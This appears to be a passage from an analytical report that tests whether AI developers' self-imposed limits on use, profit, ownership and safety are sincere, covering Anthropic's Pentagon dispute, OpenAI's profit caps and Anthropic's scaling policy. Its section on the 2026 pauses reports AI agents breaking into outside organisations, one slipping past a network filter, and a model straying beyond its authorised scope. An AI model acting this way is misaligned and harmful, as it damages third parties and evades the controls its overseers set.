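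At the end of February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation*, 2026). The government had previously reserved that label for firms connected with foreign adversaries. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, allowed six months to phase Claude out. He also claimed that defence contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, which most legal experts thought the law did not support, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the designation covered only their use of Claude in work for the department.

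The government had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The results were:

- On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the label while it considered the case, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).
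- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, in violation of the First Amendment, and she permanently barred them from enforcing it.
- On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that a supplier could be a risk without any hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

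The September ruling remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

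The court rulings are good evidence that the constraint cost Anthropic business. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports the majority's finding that Anthropic's refusal of a specific contract term prompted the order, and that its public advocacy on AI safety played no part. Lin thought officials wanted to make a public example of the company. If Lin was right, some of the loss came from speaking out, and a company that had refused quietly might have lost less. On either view, Anthropic lost Pentagon business that it could have kept by signing.

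Estimates of the loss vary by a factor of about ten. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, told the court in March that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Pentagon-related work were at risk. Across the whole business he put the possible reduction at "multiple billions", allowing for how broadly each customer might interpret the ban, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. A few days earlier, Amodei had told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected. Both statements can be true, but Rao was trying to persuade a judge that the harm was grave, while Amodei was trying to reassure customers.

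The lower figure is probably closer to what happened, because Lin's injunction still blocks the broader designation and the surviving order covers only the department's own contracts. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so a loss of $300 million would be less than 2% of that quarter's sales. The loss figures are all forecasts, and nobody has published a measured loss. In its prospectus, Anthropic only warned investors that government action could reduce revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

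When Anthropic's leaders first refused, they were clearly risking a $200 million contract, but they may not have foreseen a penalty that the government had never publicly imposed on an American company. Their later conduct is more telling, because they kept refusing after they knew the penalty. Anthropic announced that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was still complaining on CNBC that the company would not do what the department needed.

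Those nine months are weaker evidence of sincerity for two reasons. Rao told the court that the damage would be "almost impossible to reverse", and if he was right, giving in later would have recovered little. Also, because the vow was public, even leaders who had stopped caring about the limits might have held out to avoid embarrassment in front of staff and customers.

The refusal may also have brought in business. Some customers and engineers prefer a company that refuses to help with mass surveillance, and a 2% increase in sales for one quarter would have covered a $300 million loss. No published figures show whether that happened. But in February, when the president was ordering agencies to drop the product, the company had little reason to expect to profit from the dispute.

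The department was asking only for lawful uses, so Anthropic was declining work that the law allowed, and no security failure explains the refusal either. A company that did not mean its rule could have accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and told the public that the law already protected Americans from surveillance. Anthropic's choice not to do so is the strongest evidence from the cost test that any AI developer meant a limit it had set.

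Anthropic's refusal to sign is weaker evidence about its corporate structure. The limits were terms of use, which management wrote and could have given up by signing. Public benefit corporation status protects directors who put the public interest ahead of revenue, but directors of ordinary companies also have wide freedom to turn down a customer. Amodei argued the company's case in public, and his own conviction is enough to explain the refusal. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would deserve credit if the directors it appointed had stopped a chief executive who wanted to sign, or if he had known that they would.

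The two sides also disagree about how much Anthropic refused. Michael told CNBC that the terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much longer list than the two uses Anthropic names. But Freedom Bunker also reports that the Pentagon kept using Claude to support its operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. The limits evidently left room for much military work, which made them easier to adopt and may be why Anthropic did not expect to lose so much by keeping them.

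The D.C. Circuit's interpretation of FASCSA allows an agency to exclude a domestic supplier whose restrictions limit a function the government considers necessary, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the evidence before the court included Claude declining to answer researchers' questions at one agency. A model's training can therefore count against its maker, as can the terms of its contract. A company that adopts similar limits after September 2026 knowingly accepts the risk of exclusion, so the same promise is better evidence of sincerity now than when Anthropic first made it.

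### The pauses of August and September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work they would normally have continued, after their own systems had attacked outsiders. OpenAI concluded in July that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that act with little supervision, had probably broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had misconfigured, Anadolu Agency reported.

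The table lists what each company held back, along with a delay at Meta. The OpenAI entries draw on its own account in *Path to Astra* and on reports by Axios, the Press Trust of India and Reuters. Anthropic described its measures in a 31 August post, and ETV Bharat reported Meta's delay. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.

| Company | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|
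| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, September | All other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, until it had further safeguards | An agent in a training run had slipped past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
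| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks | The breaches during its tests |
| Meta, by September | The launch of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg |

The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. The two explanations are compatible, and both involve a security failure.

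These delays surely cost money, because developers compete to release the best model and a few weeks can decide whose model a customer tries. But no company has put a figure on its loss, and it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from the constraint. A developer whose agents are breaking into other people's computers faces lawsuits, angry customers and perhaps criminal inquiries if it carries on, so almost any management would stop for a while. The delays should be compared with the pause that a worried but purely commercial company would have made, and nobody outside the companies knows how long that would have been.

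The same problem affects GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that strays outside its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. A bank that asks an agent to reconcile its accounts does not want the agent exploring the payroll system. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks earlier, so it was giving up an upgrade, not its whole business. The Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had shelved the model. This counts slightly in OpenAI's favour, because a publicity exercise is less likely than if the company had announced the decision itself, though companies do sometimes leak flattering stories.

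A published threshold had a more visible effect at the start of September. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models by how much harm they could do, and OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Axios reported that OpenAI would therefore give only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities. This looks more like a case of a constraint binding than the training pauses do, because the company classified the model under a rule written beforehand and then withheld something customers would have paid for. Even so, a company with no such framework might have hesitated to sell the public a model with expert hacking skills a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

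Anthropic's halt is even harder to attribute to a rule. That February, the company had withdrawn its general pledge to pause unsafe development, as Semafor reported, so its leaders appear to have acted on the facts at the time. The most likely cause was again the security failure.

A government order can cause a bigger interruption than any of these. In the same summer the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, and the only way to comply in time was to switch them off for everyone, according to a software executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Customers lost access and Anthropic presumably lost sales. This isn't evidence about the constraints Anthropic set for itself, since any developer under the same order would have had to do the same.

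### What Meta's delay leaves for structure to explain

Meta has no nonprofit parent, public-benefit duty or mission trust. In September 2026 Zuckerberg nevertheless cited its postponement of a Muse model, while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. If an ordinary corporation postpones a launch over safety and security, similar delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are weak evidence that their governance structures mattered.

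The comparison has weaknesses. The account of the delay comes from Zuckerberg, who had a reason to mention it because it supported his argument that companies can restrain themselves. A short delay at Meta would also not be equivalent to an open-ended halt to training at OpenAI, and the problems Meta found may have been more or less serious than OpenAI's.

Meta is also an imperfect comparison because its rivals' constraints may have influenced it. Its managers read the same news as everyone else and hire from the same pool of researchers. If OpenAI and Anthropic have taught the public to expect safety thresholds and delays, Meta may have postponed its model partly for that reason. In that case, the comparison understates the constraints' effects, because Meta's behavior doesn't show what would have happened without them.

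Zuckerberg also controls most of Meta's votes, so investors cannot dismiss him for postponing a product. Anthropic's co-founders likewise hold a majority through their Class F share. A company may be able to accept a delay because shareholders can't remove its chief executive, a protection that ordinary technology companies have given founders for years. That protection supports caution only as long as the founder wants to be careful.

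A mission-bound structure could still explain sacrifices that a security failure or ordinary prudence does not. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's clause is the best candidate, because the commercial choice was to sign. The best comparison would be a developer without special constraints that held the same kind of contract and faced the same demand and threat. If that developer also refused, it would suggest that Anthropic's structure added little.

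A company's structure might also affect how long it delays. Suppose security problems of a given severity lead ordinary developers to wait four weeks and mission-bound ones to wait ten. The structure would then account for at most six weeks, and less if the mission-bound companies also had more cautious leaders. Six weeks is a long time in AI development, but a handful of incidents of different kinds cannot reveal such a gap. There is also little sign that constrained developers want to wait alone. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

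### Where the cost test fails

A sacrifice can improve a company's reputation enough to make up for the loss, but outsiders can seldom measure that gain because company accounts don't list it separately. Share prices are little help. Anthropic's shares fell back towards their offer price of $83 around the time of Michael's television interview, but they had already dropped from $111.50 to $97.17 the day before. If a company's valuation moves by hundreds of billions of dollars in a day and a half, nobody can isolate the effect of a lost defence contract.

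Timing can partly make up for the missing cost figure. A sacrifice a company makes before it has an audience, or before it can know how that audience will respond, is harder to explain as an attempt to improve its image. Anthropic's silence in 2022 meets this test better than any of the pauses in 2026, when reporters and lawmakers were already watching.

The test also misjudges constraints that nobody has yet challenged. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million defence contract while keeping limits on military use. The limits seemed to cost the company nothing, and a sceptic could have said they were for show. Seven months later, after a customer demanded their removal, the limits led to a presidential ban, though they were no more sincere than before.

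The most serious weakness is that outsiders see only the events that come to light, and companies choose most of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a sincere company keeps its rule in eight out of ten conflicts and an insincere one in two out of ten. If an outsider could examine one conflict chosen at random and found that the company had kept its rule, the likelihood ratio would be 0.8/0.2 = 4, which would raise the outsider's confidence in the company's sincerity from 50% to 80%.

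Now suppose that each company has been through ten such conflicts and discloses only those in which it kept the rule. The sincere company will almost certainly have at least one to show, and the insincere one will have at least one with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Learning that a company made at least one sacrifice therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, which raises confidence in its sincerity from 50% to 53%. The sacrifice may be real, but it is weak evidence because either company would probably have had one to publish.

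Westphal and Zajac knew how many shares each company had promised to buy, so they could count broken promises as well as kept ones. An AI developer could make a similar count possible by publishing a log of every time its rules applied and what it decided. Without such a log, the best evidence comes from people who gain nothing by praising the company. For example, the Pentagon's lawyers told a court that Anthropic's restrictions made it a danger to national security, which confirmed that the restrictions were getting in the customer's way.

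## Were limits on profit and ownership loosened when they began to bind?

A company that expects a rule to become expensive can change it before it costs anything. Outsiders will then find no sacrifice, but they can still check whether the company changed the rule just as it began to bind.

Suppose a private school promises parents that no class will have more than 20 children. The timing test has four steps.

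1. Date the rule. The school made its promise in 2020.
2. Date the moment when the rule first bound, or when the people in charge could see that it would. In March 2025 the head teacher learns that 27 children have enrolled for one class in September. She knows six months ahead that she must turn families away or hire a second teacher.
3. Date each change, using the day people agreed to it if that came before the announcement. In May 2025 the governors raise the limit to 30.
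4. Compare the gap with what routine revision would produce. If the governors revise each rule about once in five years, at no particular time, the chance that a revision falls in the three months after the enrolment figures is 5%.

If 5% of sincere schools and 60% of insincere ones would loosen the promise in those three months, the likelihood ratio is 5/60, or 1/12. An observer who was 50% confident that a school was sincere would drop to 8% after seeing it loosen the promise. But 5% is too low, because some sincere schools will find out only in a crowded year that they can't afford a second teacher. If 20% of sincere schools would loosen the promise then, the ratio is 1/3 and the observer's confidence drops to 25%.

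Nobody has measured how often AI developers routinely revise their rules, so the evidence depends mostly on what else was happening when each rule changed.

A school that promises classes of no more than 20 pupils can repeal the limit, dilute it by raising it to 30, or get around it by keeping the promise in its brochure while seating two classes of 20 in one hall with one teacher. Repeal and dilution usually leave a dated document, but getting around a limit may not, so outsiders have to notice the conduct itself.

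### OpenAI's limits in order

OpenAI has changed its limits on profit and ownership often enough for the test to have something to work on.

| Limit | Adopted | When it began to bind | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit with no investors | December 2015 | August 2017, when the founders saw how much computing power they needed | Dilution: capped-profit subsidiary, March 2019 |
| Cap on investors' returns | March 2019 | 2022, in talks over a $10 billion investment by Microsoft | Dilution: caps to rise 20% a year from 2025, agreed by January 2023 |
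| Cap on investors' returns | March 2019 | Autumn 2024, when new investors set conditions | Repeal: October 2025 |
| Nonprofit control of the business | March 2019 | November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman | Attempted repeal: plan of December 2024, withdrawn in May 2025 |
| No Microsoft rights to AGI | 2019 | Never, because nobody had declared AGI | Dilution: rights until 2032, October 2025 |

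OpenAI's inability to sell shares mattered little while its research was cheap and its backers had pledged $1 billion, though by OpenAI's account only about $130 million arrived, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat an elite human player at a video game. Sutskever told the court in Musk's lawsuit that the win made the founders realise they would "need a big computer", Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported. That month Altman asked Microsoft for an enormous amount of computing power, and a Microsoft executive told chief executive Satya Nadella that the cost made it a "non-starter", according to court documents reviewed by GeekWire.

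By March 2018, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, had heard that OpenAI planned a commercial arm. He wondered in an email whether the big donors knew, and said he could not imagine they had paid for an open research effort so that it could become a "closed, for profit thing". OpenAI created the subsidiary a year later, 19 months after the video game.

The founders changed the rule because it had begun to bind, which counts against them on a simple reading of the timing test. But they took more than a year to do it and replaced the old limit with new ones. This fits people who had decided the rule was a mistake at least as well as people who had never meant it. OpenAI went further in its defence and denied ever having promised to stay a nonprofit, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Even Musk had testified that a company with capped profits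 could be consistent with what the founders agreed. When pressed, he said, "It depends on how high the cap is", and added that if the cap was very high, OpenAI was "really a for-profit", Fortune (2026) reported.

### A ceiling that rose by 20% a year

OpenAI's 100x profit cap applied only to its first investors. The company negotiated a separate cap with each later investor and expected the multiples to fall. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap, according to Fortune (2019). Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote to colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, so she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", according to GeekWire's documents. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to the online post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

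A single-digit cap is much easier to reach. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent his board a memo that listed a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion, about seven times the money invested. GeekWire reported from the trial that, according to a footnote, the figure would grow by 20% a year from 2025. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls the $92 billion a target, but it was probably the most Microsoft could receive under its cap, because a profit forecast would be unlikely to start growing at a fixed rate in a set year.

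The Economist reported in November 2023 that a rule change would raise the original cap of 100 times the investment by 20% a year. According to the online post, OpenAI had never acknowledged this. The memo confirms the increase for Microsoft, but it is less certain that every investor received the same terms.

After n increases, the cap is 100 × 1.2ⁿ times the investment. It doubles in about 3.8 years (ln 2 / ln 1.2) and reaches about 619 times the investment after ten increases. Microsoft's $92 billion cap would grow to about $191 billion after four increases and $570 billion after ten.

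A rising cap also takes longer to reach. Imagine an investor whose stake is worth 30 times what she paid and is growing by 50% a year. She would reach a fixed cap of 100 times her investment in about three years. If the cap rose by 20% a year, as under the amendment, she would need about five and a half. If her stake grew by less than 20% a year, she would never reach the amended cap.

Raising the cap by 20% a year did far more than compensate investors for inflation, though there is an innocent reason to raise a cap over time. The Economist reported that OpenAI could reinvest all its profits until it achieved AGI, so investors might wait many years for any money, and a fixed cap becomes less generous the longer they wait. OpenAI agreed to the increase by January 2023, when Microsoft was about to commit $10 billion. Both the company seeking money and the investors supplying it preferred a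 looser rule, and the nonprofit bore the cost.

### Did the cap ever limit a payout?

No investor appears to have come close to collecting its maximum. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had taken in about $9.5 billion in revenue through its whole relationship with OpenAI, according to Quartz (2026). That is roughly a tenth of Microsoft's $92 billion maximum and less than the $13 billion it put in. On the strict definition, the cap on the largest investor never bound before it was removed. A sceptic could say that OpenAI kept the promise only while doing so required no sacrifice.

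A cap can bind before anyone is paid, however, because a buyer will pay less for a stake whose gains are limited. When the cap ended in October 2025, Microsoft received 27% of the new company, worth about $135 billion, Fortune reported. Its old ceiling after one yearly increase would have been about $110 billion. The comparison is rough because part of the $135 billion reflects the cap's removal. The gap has since widened. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI raised money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Even if new shares had cut Microsoft's holding to 20%, it would be worth $250 billion, while the old ceiling would have risen to about $132 billion.

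In May 2025, Altman justified abandoning the capped-profit structure by telling employees that it had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but did not in "a world of many great AGI companies". Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* found this illogical, because if competition had made gigantic profits unlikely, the caps would hardly matter and investors would have had little reason to push for their removal.

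That objection holds for a cap of 100 times but is weaker for the smaller caps. Suppose an investor bought in early 2024, when OpenAI was worth $86 billion according to SmartAsset, and accepted a cap of seven times her investment. Ignoring dilution by new shares, she would reach the cap on paper once the company was worth about $600 billion, and by March 2026 it was worth $852 billion. A cap of that size can therefore restrict investors even in a company with many rivals. Altman may well have been right about the competition, but competition does not explain why the caps had to be removed. Nor does it explain the 20% increase, which OpenAI had accepted by January 2023, two months after it launched ChatGPT, when it had an obvious lead.

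### Money with a deadline

The repeal closely followed new investors' demands. A funding round in autumn 2024 required OpenAI to restructure within two years, and a later round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank gave it until the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*. Obsolete cites reports that investors in the two rounds could reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI missed the deadlines.

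On 27 December 2024 OpenAI publicly confirmed that it planned to turn its business into a Delaware public benefit corporation. Fortune (2024) observed that OpenAI's unusual structure was now making it harder to raise money. Under OpenAI's plan, the nonprofit would also have given up control in exchange for a large shareholding. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI abandoned that exchange but kept its plan to remove the profit caps. It signed a preliminary agreement with Microsoft on 11 September. On 28 October, two months before SoftBank's deadline, it completed the recapitalization, which exchanged the old claims on profit for ordinary shares.

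OpenAI proposed ending nonprofit control 13 months after the nonprofit's board used its power to dismiss Altman. It gave its need for capital as the reason. But investors put in $122 billion in March 2026, according to SmartAsset, with the nonprofit still in control, which doesn't support the idea that they insisted on independence from it. The condition they evidently cared about was the end of the profit caps.

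OpenAI's decision to drop the plan is weak evidence of sincerity, since either attorney general could have gone to court to stop it. Obsolete reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the decision but told the company, "Had you done this back in December, it would have looked like principle."

### OpenAI's case for the exchange

OpenAI's strongest argument is that the old arrangement promised the nonprofit large sums at an unknown date, while the new one gave it assets immediately. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the nonprofit's shares at about $130 billion and announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks. He wrote that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives".

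The history gives this some support. According to GeekWire, Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants or research it had produced. His answer may not be complete, since OpenAI's 2019 announcement credited the nonprofit with educational programmes, but the right to profits above the cap had not yet paid for much. His testimony also implies that the nonprofit had no full-time staff for some months after it received its shares.

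OpenAI also needed capital, and its March 2026 round raised more than many large companies are worth. But this does not show that it had to free existing investors from limits they had already accepted. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, arguing that OpenAI could have offered uncapped shares to new investors only. He also doubts that the threat to reclaim money was serious, because investors who had bought at a valuation below $200 billion would not want a refund when the company was worth $500 billion.

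Microsoft's contract was an obstacle to Mowshowitz's alternative. Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of the money investors had contributed in 2019, and major decisions, including changes to the company's structure, needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the money. Wetter testified that this requirement covered the conversion to a public benefit corporation. Microsoft could therefore block the new structure until it liked the terms. This helps explain why OpenAI lifted the old caps along with the new ones, but OpenAI had itself agreed to that veto in the same year that it adopted the cap.

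### What the nonprofit gave up

Mowshowitz estimates that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion and thinks a loss above $500 billion is plausible. The loss depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns and how far the old caps would have risen.

He cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the old caps limited investors to about $272 billion in total. Suppose that OpenAI eventually pays its owners V billion dollars, and that under the old caps investors would have collected up to their limit before the nonprofit took the rest. The nonprofit would have received V − 272 under the old rules, and it receives 0.26V now that it holds 26% of the shares. These amounts are equal when V is about 368, so the nonprofit gained from the exchange if OpenAI pays out less than $368 billion and lost if it pays out more.

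The table repeats the calculation with the caps doubled, which would take about four yearly increases, and with the caps after ten increases. It assumes the 20% rise applied to every investor. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Total paid to owners | Nonprofit's share, original caps | Nonprofit's share, caps doubled | Nonprofit's share, after ten increases | Nonprofit's share, 26% of the shares |
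|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 78 |
| 500 | 228 | 0 | 0 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 728 | 456 | 0 | 260 |
| 3,000 | 2,728 | 2,456 | 1,316 | 780 |

If the original caps applied and OpenAI paid out a total of $1 trillion, the exchange cost the nonprofit $468 billion, in line with Mowshowitz's higher figure. After ten increases in the caps, the nonprofit would do better with its shares unless OpenAI paid out more than about $2.3 trillion. So by January 2023, a clause that attracted much less attention may already have taken away a large part of what the critics say the nonprofit lost in October 2025.

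These numbers are rough, since Levine made his estimate before OpenAI's latest fundraising and Mowshowitz thinks it was low even then. A higher starting limit would make the exchange look better for the nonprofit. Any future sale of shares will shrink the nonprofit's 26% stake. It also holds a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 17% a year. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant would provide.

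Microsoft also gained rights to the technology. Its first agreements gave it no claim on anything OpenAI built after reaching AGI, and OpenAI's board would have decided when that had happened. The 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's access, including to AGI, until 2032 and requires an independent panel to verify any declaration of AGI. The original limit never cost anyone anything, but it was the one most likely to matter if OpenAI succeeded. Loosening it made Microsoft's investment more valuable at no immediate expense to OpenAI.

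On balance, the timing counts against the cap as sincere self-binding. OpenAI loosened it twice, both times when investors with large sums to offer wanted it loosened and before any payout had reached it. The two changes are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be, because the same shortage of capital lay behind both. The record most directly tests Altman's sincerity, because he helped design the cap, was still chief executive when OpenAI repealed it, and was one of very few of the eight 2019 directors still on the board in 2025. The repeal is weaker evidence about the other founders.

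### xAI and Inflection

Musk's xAI has reportedly given up its benefit-corporation status. Altman still described it as a benefit corporation in May 2025, as did Transformer that October. If the reports are right, the change went largely unnoticed, even by a rival and specialist journalists.

This kind of repeal is harder to interpret than OpenAI's. Benefit-corporation status is easy to keep because the public can't enforce it, so a company that had adopted the label for show would normally have good reason to keep it. Dropping it suggests either that someone expected the duty to get in the way, perhaps in a merger or a lawsuit, or that the company's lawyers were simplifying its paperwork. The timing test could help tell these apart, but only with the date of the legal filing and a record of the deals under negotiation that month. OpenAI, by contrast, compensated its nonprofit for the loss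 of the cap and had to defend the exchange to two attorneys general.

In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and acquired rights to use its technology. Inflection's public-benefit duty applied to its directors when they made decisions for the company, but not to Microsoft, which is an ordinary corporation. Most of what the duty had been meant to govern therefore moved outside its scope without any need to change Inflection's charter.

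The transfer is poor evidence that Inflection's founders had been insincere. A small company competing with much richer ones might have made the same deal under any charter, and there is no sign that the duty had blocked a decision beforehand. The transfer is much better evidence that the constraint was weak. Ownership rules govern shares and votes, but an AI developer's value lies largely in staff who can resign and models it can license. In November 2023, Microsoft had prepared to hire OpenAI's staff in much the same way, at an estimated cost of $25 billion, which would have left the nonprofit in full control of a company with almost no employees.

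## Were safety policies and limits on use loosened when they began to bind?

OpenAI had to satisfy investors and two attorneys general before it could remove its profit cap. A company's managers or board can usually change a safety policy or a list of forbidden uses without a shareholder vote, so these rules change more often, for good reasons as well as bad ones. A company may have good reason to revise them when engineers find out which tests work or models acquire abilities that nobody foresaw. Suspicious timing is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith for these changes than it was for the removal of the profit cap.

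### Four signs of learning or convenience

Suppose a swimming pool promises one lifeguard for every 30 swimmers, and in the first hot week of July the manager changes the ratio to one for every 40. She may have learned that the old ratio was stricter than necessary, or she may not want to pay for another lifeguard. Four facts would help a parent tell which.

One test is whether she gave her reasons before she was under pressure. If she argued for the change in January, when the pool was half empty, she probably believed it. A reason she first gives in July may still be correct, but it is weaker evidence that she believes it, because anyone short of money would have found one.

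Another sign is whether the rules moved in both directions. A manager who is correcting mistakes should find that some rules were too strict and others too lax, so she might allow more adults per lifeguard but fewer toddlers. A manager who is saving money will mostly find rules that were too strict. She can fake this sign by adding several cheap rules while removing one expensive rule, so the parent has to consider what each change costs.

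The parent should also ask what replaced the old rule. The replacement is as strong as the old rule if it would make the pool turn people away about as often. A promise to publish monthly accident figures would be useful, but it would not keep anyone out of a crowded pool.

The last fact to check is whether an outsider reviewed the change before it took effect. Review by a lifeguards' association that could have refused consent is the best evidence. Review by an association that could only comment is weaker evidence, and review by a consultant whom the manager chose and paid is weaker still.

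### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put its existing models at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of copying themselves without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic would need security good enough that criminal groups were unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make a model work. Before release, experts would have to try to get dangerous help from it and fail.

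Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. It expected the ASL-3 rules to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

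Anthropic also wrote in its 2023 policy that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. It allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, tightened some parts of the policy and loosened others. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research and began writing formal reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards. It also stopped treating signs of self-replication as an automatic trigger for ASL-3, dropped a fixed safety margin from its tests, and lengthened the maximum interval between tests from three months to six.

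In a public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its latest tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It explained that the short interval had pushed teams to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones. This is believable, although a sceptic would point out that the company missed a deadline and then moved it. The three-day delay gained the company almost nothing, and outsiders could hardly have discovered the lapse if Anthropic had not reported it.

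Version 2.0 also made a more important change, which Anthropic left out of its list of the most notable ones. It extended the exception for a rogue state to ordinary competitors, so that Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle from then on. Like the yearly increase in OpenAI's profit cap, this clause weakened a promise well before the company publicly repealed it, and few people noticed.

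### The weeks before ASL-3

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy twice in the eight weeks before that.

On 31 March, version 2.1 dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level before training a model that needed the level below. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels, and promised to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 2.1 also added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes.

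On 14 May, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version also excluded any insider whom Anthropic classed as sophisticated or whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that amateurs seeking help with a biological weapon were more likely to get it by tricking the public version. This argument is convincing for the main danger ASL-3 addressed. It is less convincing for theft in general, because a stolen model can spread to people who want it for other purposes, and outside hackers often work through an employee's account.

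Version 2.2 came eight days before the launch. Anthropic revised the policy four times between September 2023 and February 2026, or about once every seven months, so a revision would fall in any given eight-day period by chance about 4% of the time. As with the school's class limit, the probability is higher for a sincere company, because in the weeks before a standard first applies, staff compare its wording with what they have built.

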